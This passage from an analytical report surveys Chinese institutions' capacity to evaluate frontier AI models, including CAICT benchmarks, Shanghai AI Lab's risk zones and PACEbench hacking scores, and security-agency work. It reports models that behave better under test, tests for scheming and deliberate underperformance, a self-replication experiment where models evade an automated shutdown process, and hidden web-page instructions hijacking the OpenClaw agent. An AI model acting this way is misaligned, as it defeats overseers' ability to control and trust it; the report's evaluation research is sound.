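On 10 February 2026, less than three months after that report, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It added tests for AI agents and for industries such as energy, finance and transport. It also added a section on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. These additions brought the stated scope of CAICT's testing much closer to that of CAISI and UK AISI.

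CAICT knows the research on models that behave better when they recognise a test. Its governance report describes such models and lists ways to detect this behaviour. One method, which the report credits to the British evaluator Apollo Research, disguises a test as routine work to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, for example in chemistry or biology. Another confuses the model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use. The report presents these as methods that others have proposed and gives no results of CAICT's own.

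The tests that CAICT carried out or announced in 2026 were more practical:

- **Agents on personal devices.** The first results of the year showed that these agents seldom generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks.
- **Agent skills.** A skill is a packaged set of tools, data or services that an agent can call on. On 21 April CAICT began testing whether skills run correctly, stay under control and comply with the rules, using 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items, according to the weekly bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026).
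- **Customer service.** CAICT launched a first batch of assessments for AI marketing and customer-service platforms.
- **The June and July round.** Firms could register for tests that included the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which developers build large models, as well as the use of agents in security work.

By April 2026, CAICT had published no results from the benchmark's new frontier section, whose outline includes deception and loss of control. AI Safety in China noted then that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

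### The measure of coding autonomy

CAICT planned to assess an "AI coding autonomy rate" in its June and July round. This test could be more important than the others, and Ding singled it out as especially interesting. The announcement gave few details, and the name could refer to two quite different things.

It could mean the share of a company's code that AI writes. In April 2026, Google put that share at 75% of its new code. Such a figure shows how far a company has changed the way it works, but it is only weak evidence of whose model is better, because a cautious firm with an excellent model might let AI write less of its code than a bold firm with a mediocre model would.

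The autonomy rate could instead mean the share of set programming tasks that a model finishes without human help. This would measure capability, provided the tasks were hard enough and stayed secret. A model that completes 90 of 100 small repairs may fail at every project that would take an engineer a week, so CAICT would have to report results by difficulty. If it gave every firm's best model the same tasks and repeated the test every few months, officials would have an early indication if one developer was moving ahead. They would also learn something about which firms could hand more of their own AI research to their models.

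CAICT put the measure under "AI infrastructure safety", where nothing else looks like a comparison of frontier models. That placement doesn't particularly support the more useful interpretation, though I wouldn't read much into a category name.

### How independent are CAICT's tests?

CAICT's access varies by programme. For the coding study, it could choose any models with published weights. In the 2026 safety rounds, companies register to take part and receive certificates afterwards. Voluntary entry is reasonable for a certification scheme, but it allows a firm to stay out if it has an unusually strong internal model or expects a bad result. Officials most need to know about these models, and CAICT has the least access to them.

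The companies that CAICT tests also help develop its tests and thinking. The safety benchmark is a joint project with industry, and CAICT's governance report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for guidance and support. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT jointly own *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), a report on the safety of large models. A year later, nine of the 15 models in CAICT's coding study came from Alibaba. A CAICT laboratory has also agreed to build a benchmark for car services with Autohome, according to CAICT's *CTTL-T has joined hands with Autohome to promote the application of LLM*.

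None of this shows that a firm saw the questions in advance or influenced its own score. Developers often know best how their models fail, so a government tester should consult them. But a partner that contributes test items, or learns how CAICT writes them, can prepare its models for the test, and CAICT considers the methods for detecting such preparation immature. To test for dangerous capabilities, CAICT would need questions that no developer had helped to write.

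How far CAICT controls the grading is harder to judge. It assigns the risk ratings and certificate levels, so firms do not simply grade themselves, as they largely do for registration. But where CAICT relies on judge models, its scores inherit those models' biases.

CAICT's staff can do serious technical work. With researchers from two universities, they disclosed a vulnerability in the AI agent OpenClaw and provided a patch. Hardware is also not a great obstacle to testing open models, since CAICT reports that a single server with eight of Baidu's chips can run the full DeepSeek-R1. Repeated attempts at long agent tasks would take far more computing power. CAICT does not state in its two reports how many people or how much computing power it devotes to evaluations.

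It is also unclear who pays for the testing. Ding's account of the 2026 round mentions registration and certificates but no fee or public budget. A tester that depends on fees has a reason to keep its customers happy. The certificates clearly have commercial value, since SenseTime advertised its own.

CAICT usually omits model names when it publishes safety scores. A likely reason is that firms would stop volunteering if their failures became public, though this is an inference. Companies with good results can still announce them, while those with bad results remain anonymous. Omitting the names seriously limits outside researchers, who cannot tell which two coding models received the high-risk rating.

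Anonymous scores need not hinder the state. CAICT knows which model received which score and can presumably tell its ministry, so an official who wanted the names could probably get them easily. CAICT already has contacts in government. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the governance report's four authors as affiliated with CAICT, the Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

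Ding views CAICT favourably mainly because it keeps publishing results. When he compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025, he called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates", with new results every quarter. The groups behind the other two, SuperCLUE-Safety and Flames, had added nothing since January 2024 and December 2023 respectively. He is right that this matters, since a tester that publishes only once can't track a fast-moving technology. But CAICT's safety updates keep changing topic, from prompt attacks to hallucination to coding to agents on phones, so readers can't use them to follow one dangerous ability through successive generations of models. Fangsheng is more consistent over time, but it tests general ability, and CAICT has not published comparable results on hacking or biological knowledge.

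### A second benchmark under the same ministry

In July 2026 another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build its own safety benchmark. The centre argued that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standard testing platform to help it comply with the rules. The benchmark described in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) resembles registration more than a frontier capability test. It would cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

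It would address 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's registration rules, so the centre was probably working from the same list. It planned to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs until something breaks. Those methods could reveal weaknesses that a firm's own 1,000 sample questions would miss. The six areas do not include hacking skill, biological knowledge or the ability to work unsupervised.

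When the notice appeared, the centre was still looking for partners and had no working test. Its plan would also let the companies help write the benchmark, as CAICT already does. A second tester under the same ministry could still be useful if the two checked each other's results on the same models, but the published plan does not mention this.

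## Do the China AI Safety and Development Association and its member laboratories test models?

CAICT belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The association does not test models, but several of its members do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest. It has published scores for how well rival Chinese firms' models can hack, which CAICT has not done.

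### An association without testers

CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association" and puts development before safety. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), its website listed eight members:

- CAICT and another MIIT body, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)
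- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number and where several of its leading figures are based. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, heads Tsinghua's College of AI. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, runs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson.

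The association has official support, though nobody has explained what form it takes. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Fu wrote that it was set up with government support, and an NDRC official later confirmed this publicly.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, give the fullest account of the association, based on dozens of interviews. They found that its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government, and it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models at home. It seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

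In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, and a coalition spared the government from choosing between them. The drawback is that each member tests whatever suits its own research, and nobody is responsible for combining the results into one assessment of who is ahead.

The finding still held in mid-2026, when Asia Society reported that the network itself did not test or evaluate models, and there is no public sign of a change since. CnAISDA's visible work has been at conferences. It hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It also reissued the industry safety commitments that CAICT had drafted there, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

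CnAISDA's founding proposal calls for the international community to track the most advanced AI systems that may exist and to set early warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe. This would require measuring the systems' capabilities, and in China that work would fall to CnAISDA's members.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. It is a method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. It breaks each threat into the setting where the model is used, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible.

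The tester uses this analysis to set a red line, which marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line, which marks a concrete scenario that could lead to it. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model that has crossed only the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

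The laboratory applied the method to 18 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and five foreign developers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports these results:

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models in the green zone |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models in the green zone |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
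| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

This work was much closer to British and American practice than anything Chinese institutions had published before. The laboratory tested whether models underperform on purpose, and it ran some of its tests on Inspect, software that UK AISI had released. Its cyber tests measured skill by counting how often models succeeded in breaking into practice systems, whereas CAICT's coding study mixed willingness with skill.

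The zones are of little use for spotting a capability lead. Every model in the cyber tests landed in the green zone, so a firm could have been far ahead of its rivals and still been rated green. The label "uncontrolled AI research and development" is also misleading. That test examined whether a model pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing others, not how well it can do AI research, an ability that might help a leading firm pull further ahead.

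The same report ranks models by ability on 12 sets of tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics and tool use. DeepSeek-R1 tied with OpenAI's o4-mini at 86.7% on a mathematics competition, but scored 47.9% on programming-contest problems, compared with o4-mini's 62.9%.

Comparisons between Chinese firms were less reliable. The largest Alibaba model tested had 72 billion parameters and DeepSeek's had 685 billion, so the scores could not be used to determine which company was stronger. On the programming-contest problems, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters scored 34.5%, twice the score of the 32-billion-parameter version. A fault in the test set-up is a more likely explanation than a real difference in ability.

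*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in February 2026 and added 13 newer models. These included models from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai, so the laboratory had now tested models from most of China's leading developers. Two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, were proprietary, which shows that the laboratory does not test only models with published weights.

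The update covered only five of the seven areas. It contained no new biological or chemical tests, and its new self-replication experiment used none of the 13 newer models, only models that were about a year old at the time. In that experiment, a model runs as a service on a computer cluster while an automated process keeps shutting down its copies. To succeed, the model has to set up a separate copy that the process does not reach. DeepSeek-V3 did this in half of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 70%. The instructions told the models to keep the service running, so the results are better evidence of ability than of any urge to survive.

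Both editions cover only models available before a cut-off date, 10 July 2025 for the first and 31 January 2026 for the second. Neither lists an unreleased model.

### PACEbench and the limits of a hacking score

PACEbench is the laboratory's most useful test for comparing firms. Researchers there built it with colleagues from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and published it in October 2025. They thought existing hacking tests were too easy, partly because those tests assume every target is vulnerable. A real attacker has to find the vulnerable machine among many secure ones.

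The researchers tested seven models. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the models solved some simple tasks involving a single security flaw, did much worse on networks of several machines, and never got past a real firewall. The researchers concluded that such models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

The February 2026 edition has 32 tasks. In 17 of them the model attacks one machine with a known, real-world flaw. Seven involve several machines, usually a mixture of vulnerable and secure ones. Five require a chain of attacks, in which the model must break into one machine to reach the next, and three put a firewall in front of the target. Each model gets up to five attempts at a task. The overall score is

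0.2*A* + 0.3*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*D*,

where *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are the average results on the single, mixed, chained and defended tasks. For Qwen3-max this gives 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0, or about 0.19. Liu and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Developer | Single | Mixed | Chained | Defended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
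| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
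| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

An official could learn a good deal from this table about whether one Chinese firm had pulled ahead in hacking. Among these models, no Chinese firm had done so in January 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were close together, and the best American model scored about 75% higher than the best Chinese one. The absence of DeepSeek is a serious gap.

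The report's text contradicts its results in two places, though. According to the text, no model got past a firewall, but the table lists a success rate of one in three for three models. The overall scores include those successes, and without them MiniMax's score would fall from 0.153 to about 0.09. The text also describes Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored lower. Some sentences may be left over from an earlier draft or edition. Singer and colleagues had already written that the quality of evaluations by CnAISDA's members was sometimes unclear, and errors like these would matter if a ministry were relying on the results.

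Grok 4's score is also questionable. It solved one of the 17 simplest tasks, far fewer than ByteDance's model with only 36 billion parameters. Grok 4 may have been that weak at hacking, but it may also have refused the tasks or worked poorly with the testers' tools.

A larger problem is that the February tests may not have elicited the models' full capabilities. A model needs a program around it, called an agent framework, to run commands and keep track of an attack. *PACEbench* (2025) compared two frameworks using the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers' own framework, PACEagent, scored 65.2% higher overall than an existing one, CAI, and used only 28% more tokens. Yet the February tests used CAI. The laboratory gave it extra tools, which may have closed some of the gap, but the scores could still be well below what the models could do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that determined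 attackers might get better results from the models.

Many of the tasks also come from public collections of known flaws. These may have been in the models' training data, which could have inflated the scores by a different amount for each model.

Newer models soon made the report's conclusions out of date. Liu and colleagues wrote that no model could complete their longest attack chain, which crossed two parts of a network. Five months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack set by UK AISI and CAISI, though only once. The tests differ, so nobody can calculate from these figures how much Moonshot had improved, but its earlier model, Kimi K2, had come second to last on PACEbench. Seven months passed between the laboratory's two editions, and an official who relied on the February table in July would have badly underestimated the company.

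### The Beijing bodies

BAAI, another CnAISDA member, runs FlagEval, a public platform for comparing models. Singer and colleagues count BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the members that have done substantial work on safety evaluation. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on finding weaknesses in AI systems.

In March 2025 the American government put BAAI on the Entity List, which prohibits organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. This probably makes it harder for BAAI to test the best American models on ordinary commercial terms. BAAI could still compare Chinese firms' models with one another, but would find it harder to measure how far they are from the world's frontier.

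The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is separate from BAAI and was not one of CnAISDA's eight founding members, but its director, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of the association's leading experts. Singer and colleagues say the institute functions like an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to run safety-related evaluations of Chinese models.

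In February 2026 the institute's researchers published *ForesightSafety Bench*, a benchmark for frontier risks (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its author list gives a rough idea of the institute's staffing. Of the 21 authors, 20 name Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, but only one names it alone. The other 19 also belong to bodies such as a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, its university, or a group called Long-term AI. The institute can evidently draw on a sizeable research team, but much of that team has other work to do. A government that needed a new model tested within a week would want people who could set their other work aside.

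A third Beijing body opened in the city's western district of Mentougou on 1 March 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) lists its functions as testing data and AI security, assessing risks and developing standards. The centre is meant to use the district's computing power to fill gaps in the region's security governance and support local industry.

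The announcement mentions no frontier models, no tests of hacking or biological knowledge, and no power to obtain a model from a developer, so it doesn't support all that the centre's name suggests. The most likely customers are companies that want to check an AI product before using it in a setting such as a hospital or a government office. If the centre has a lot of computing power, though, it could become useful to a better-qualified tester that needs to run long agent tasks.

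### Concordia AI's monitor

The most regular public tracking of dangerous AI capabilities in China comes from outside the government. Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework, launched a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The platform covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, and gives each model a Risk Index in each area.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported the first results. Over a year, the highest Risk Index on record rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores, although they were among the most capable in the world. The index, like CAICT's coding results, evidently reflects both a model's ability and its safeguards, so a rise alone is not evidence of a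 breakthrough.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the August increase may come from changes to the tests in the new version. Even so, this was the kind of early warning that a government would want, and Concordia AI published it within weeks of that summer's model releases.

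Concordia AI has no legal power over developers, and it also works with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai. This collaboration may well make Z.ai's releases safer and teach Concordia AI how a developer thinks about risk. But it also gives Concordia AI, a small organisation, a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models an independent monitor ought to judge.

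### Expertise without authority

If the Shanghai AI Laboratory put a new Alibaba model in the red zone, the laboratory's framework would call for Alibaba to suspend the model. The laboratory could publish the result or contact a ministry, but it could not force Alibaba to comply or to provide a model for testing.

Asia Society calls this an expertise-authority gap. The bodies that know most about testing frontier models often have little regulatory or political power, while the bodies with power lack testing specialists. Asia Society finds the same problem in the United States, where CAISI has the specialists but cannot block a model's release.

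The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment since April 2024. Asia Society found no sign that China's technical institutes had comparable ties to specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity, or to the police, that would let them test models under classified conditions. It also thinks that CnAISDA has good relations with Chinese developers but hasn't placed testers inside them as deeply as CAISI has inside US developers. An outside think tank would struggle to see secret arrangements, so these findings are better evidence about the public institutes than about the Chinese state as a whole.

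The argument is convincing that expert bodies lack authority, but its claim that powerful bodies lack expertise is harder to establish because the security services publish so little. The gap between expertise and authority is also narrower in standard-setting, because the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. If that group wrote PACEbench or a similar test into a national standard, the CAC could require firms to take it. Until then, the laboratory depends on public access to models and the goodwill of firms.

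### Are these laboratories part of the state?

Whether publicly funded laboratories count as "the state" depends on the question being asked. DigiChina points out that some of CnAISDA's members sit under ministries and that all are subject to state supervision. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials. If a senior leader asked the Shanghai AI Laboratory to test a model, the laboratory would be very unlikely to refuse. In that sense, the state has access to people who can run serious capability evaluations and does not have to rely entirely on what the firms report.

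But the state can have capable testers available without knowing what they find. Liu and colleagues were doing research when they chose ten models, ran them on PACEbench and published a paper. Such work becomes a state assessment if an official has commissioned it, or at least receives it and can act on it. The laboratory's tests of published models meet much of the standard for independence from developers, because the laboratory picks the tasks, checks the answers by machine and writes its own report. Outsiders cannot see whether any ministry asks for this work, decides which models matter most or sets a deadline.

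Findings can reach officials in several ways, including through people such as Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng, who sits on it. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts may already have influenced the leadership. They point to a Politburo study session in April 2025, whose official summary called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

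The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, provides a more direct route to the regulator. In November 2026 its AI safety programme published a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. The writing group was drawn partly from Beijing-AISI, with contributions from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It defines frontier AI by what a model can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power, whereas the draft export rules set a parameter limit.

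Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. This pattern fits CnAISDA fairly well, although they did not intend their assessment as a verdict on any one country. Their report excludes military uses and does not represent any government's views.

It is unclear how much influence such reports have. The conference published a similar one in 2025 that, according to AI Safety in China, could shape the CAC's views. But the official summaries of that year's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety, which suggested that experts rather than senior politicians were pushing the issue.

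Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees the CAC, so Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology, provides another channel through the party's science commission. State media can also report findings, and both *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper have covered Concordia AI's monitor.

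All of these channels suit general warnings, such as that models are getting better at hacking, but a report of a capability lead would have to specify which firm's model is ahead, on which tests, and by how much. The published accounts describe experts advising leaders, but none describes an official receiving a laboratory's scores for a particular model and acting on them.

The planned AI talks between China and the United States could change this. Asia Society suggests they may force Beijing to concentrate frontier model testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give that group more power, if only because American officials will want to know whom to talk to.

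## What can the security services, the police and the PLA test?

The security agencies and the military publish far less about AI testing than CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory does. Official statements, public records and press reports document some of their work. Other work can only be inferred, and much is unknown.

Little is documented about what these bodies can test. The police inspect registered AI services, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) has warned the public about an AI agent, and PLA units have sought systems built on commercial models. It is unknown whether any of them measures the limits of a frontier model. Asia Society describes the MSS, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) and the PLA as having strong cyber expertise. It is therefore plausible that they do some testing of models' hacking ability, but this is an inference from their expertise and doesn't extend to other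 abilities.

### The state-security evaluation centre

If the MSS tests AI models, it most likely does so at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), which checks the security of hardware and software. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, reported in 2017 that CNITSEC belonged to the ministry and ran China's national database of software flaws. The database generally listed new flaws sooner than its American counterpart, taking 13 days on average compared with 33, but it was unusually slow to list some of the most dangerous ones. Recorded Future concluded that the MSS was probably first checking whether its hackers could use them.

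The centre has a record of getting companies to let it inspect their products. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to let it inspect the source code of Windows. Since late 2023 CNITSEC has helped draw up lists of approved processors and operating systems for government buyers. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that applicants for these lists had to hand over their complete development records and code. A similar scheme for AI could give the centre unpublished model weights. It is unknown whether the centre has ever examined a frontier model. The clearest public sign of its interest in AI evaluation is its seat in TC260's working group.

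The work of a municipal body in the same field gives some idea of how information-security testers test AI. The Shanghai Information Security Testing, Evaluation and Certification Center launched a public testing platform on 14 September 2026, according to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026). One module checks a model's answers for illegal content, bias and factual errors. Others check the labels on AI-generated material and detect deepfakes.

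The platform's code module uses AI to test ordinary software. A group of AI agents searches a program for flaws, another agent removes false alarms, and the system produces a working demonstration of each flaw. An engineer who builds such a system has to choose a model to run it, and the simplest way is to try several and count the flaws each one finds. If CNITSEC uses AI to look for flaws in the same way, it may already have a rough ranking of Chinese models at this task, even if it never set out to evaluate them. This is an inference, and the ranking would cover only the models it had tried.

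### What experts in software flaws can judge

A good test of hacking ability needs targets that no model has seen before, a reliable way to tell whether an attack worked, and an estimate of how hard the attack is for a person. An agency that collects software flaws has unusually good access to all three. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their network products to MIIT within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the MSS receives reports from this system. Unpublished flaws make much better test questions than the known ones used in much of PACEbench.

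The state may also have suitable practice networks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, mentions leaked technical documents that appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on the critical infrastructure of neighbouring countries. The operators may also have meant to train AI on it. Testers could use such a platform to measure a model's ability, much as British and American testers use a simulated company network. It is unknown whether anyone has run a general-purpose model on it.

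Suppose CNITSEC has 60 unpublished flaws and copies of two Chinese models running on its own machines. One model builds working attacks for 24 of the flaws and the other for 9. The centre's experts needed between a day and three weeks for each flaw. The MSS would then know three things that no public test in China provides together: which model was better at hacking, by how much, and roughly how it compared with a skilled employee.

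These questions are valuable because they are secret. If the centre put them to a model on a firm's servers, the ministry would give away flaws that it might want to keep to itself. The ministry's best tests therefore suit models with open weights much better than a closed service or an internal model.

Knowing about software flaws does not make someone good at elicitation either. The PACEbench comparison of agent frameworks suggests that excellent hackers with a poor framework could easily conclude that a strong model was weak. CNITSEC would also need machine-learning engineers to do the work properly.

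Expertise in flaws is even less useful for testing a model's ability to do AI research, which may matter more for a capability lead. A tester might ask the model to invent a better training method, give it enough computing power to run experiments, and compare the result with what good researchers achieve in the same time. The tester has to know which problems are unsolved but solvable, and be able to tell a real improvement from a lucky run. Testing general ability requires a broad set of tasks in areas such as mathematics, science and office work.

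A model that writes better programs will usually be better at attacking them, so a sudden jump in hacking ability would be a useful hint that a firm had made broader progress. It could also mean that the firm had trained its model heavily on security work. A firm that had automated much of its own research might have a model that was only average at breaking into networks, and an agency that tested only hacking would miss that progress.

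### The OpenClaw warnings

The OpenClaw agent is the best documented case of the security agencies examining an AI product. AI Safety in China sets out the sequence. On 5 February, MIIT's National Vulnerability Database warned of relatively high security risks in certain versions. In mid-March, CNCERT described four problems:

- Web pages could contain hidden instructions that made the agent leak data.
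- The agent could misunderstand what its user wanted.
- Plugins could be malicious.
- The software had known flaws that attackers could exploit.

The MSS followed a week later with a guide for the public that used the agent's nickname in its title, "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The phrase soon had more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. The guide warned that OpenClaw could be used to spread misinformation.

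These agencies evidently have people who can work out how an agent fails, or at least understand the work of those who can. But OpenClaw is a program that connects a language model to a user's files and applications, and the user chooses the model. The warnings mostly concern that program and how people set it up. A leaked password is just as serious whichever model the agent uses, so an agency could do this work well and learn very little about whose model is strongest.

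By the time the MSS published its guide, about six weeks after MIIT's first warning, OpenClaw was already a craze. Popularity is a sensible reason to issue consumer advice, but an unreleased model has no users, so no similar signal would draw an agency's attention to it.

### What the minister has written about assessment

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI at least twice in 2026. In April he called for national security work to shift from reacting to events towards "early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping", according to Trivium China (2026). In September he published a longer article in a magazine that the CAC publishes. Much of it is political, and it opens by going through eight aspects of Xi Jinping's statements on AI governance, as translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026).

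The article then lists six kinds of risk, beginning with political security and then cyberattacks. The Chinese text of the list is in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen sees two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which attackers find flaws on an industrial scale and automatically link them into complete attacks. He also returns to OpenClaw and similar agents, whose users risk losing control of their devices and leaking sensitive data.

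So the minister follows hacking ability closely enough to name particular models. How the ministry formed its view of them is unknown. Everything in the passage could have come from public reports by the developers and Western testers. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

Chen's list of risks names no Chinese model, although British and American testers had published Kimi K3's hacking results in July. The list therefore gives no evidence that the MSS measures domestic models. The MSS may still have known about those results, because Chen was writing about threats to China, and a minister has little reason to present a national success as one of them.

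Chen recommends stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, research into where AI is heading, and closer coordination between government departments, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. This suggests that in September 2026 the government had no shared early-warning system that satisfied him, though the MSS might still have had its own testers. His proposals, at least as China Daily reports them, do not specify who would run the platform, whether it would test models itself, or whether it would cover models that firms had not released. The description could fit either a platform with a laboratory or one that collected incident reports and news.

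### What the police inspect

The police have the best documented programme of the three, but it has little to do with capability. During 2026 the MPS's network security bureau organised local police to inspect AI models and services already registered with the CAC. The inspectors checked whether operators were meeting their legal duties on information, network and data security. The bureau summarised the findings on 6 December in a statement carried by 每经网 (*公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护*, 2026).

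They found much the same weakness in all three areas. Most operators had focused on getting the model to produce fewer wrong statements, but could not show that they controlled what happened to its output or to the data passing through it. Some had bought security equipment and never used it, or had written rules that nobody followed. The bureau warned that a rule may count against a company in an inspection if the company cannot prove it followed the rule.

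The bureau also said that registration is "an entry procedure, not proof of safety", so at least one powerful ministry does not treat the CAC's approval as the final judgment on a model. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model must still complete its own registration and security assessment.

The inspections are more independent than the registration tests that firms run on themselves, since officers can ask for records and check whether a safeguard is in use. But the inspections examine how a service is run, so a weak model could pass as easily as a strong one. The statement doesn't mention hacking ability, biological knowledge or comparisons between models. It also covers only registered models and services, which leaves out anything a firm hasn't released.

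The ministry does most of its technical work at its Third Research Institute in Shanghai. The institute has tested security products such as firewalls for many years, and it has a seat in TC260's working group alongside CNITSEC. This suggests it can test an AI product against a written standard, as its laboratories already do with security products. Whether it has the staff and computing power to find the upper limit of a frontier model's capabilities is unknown.

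### The PLA as a customer for commercial models

In public records the PLA appears mostly as a buyer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and reported in 2025 that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

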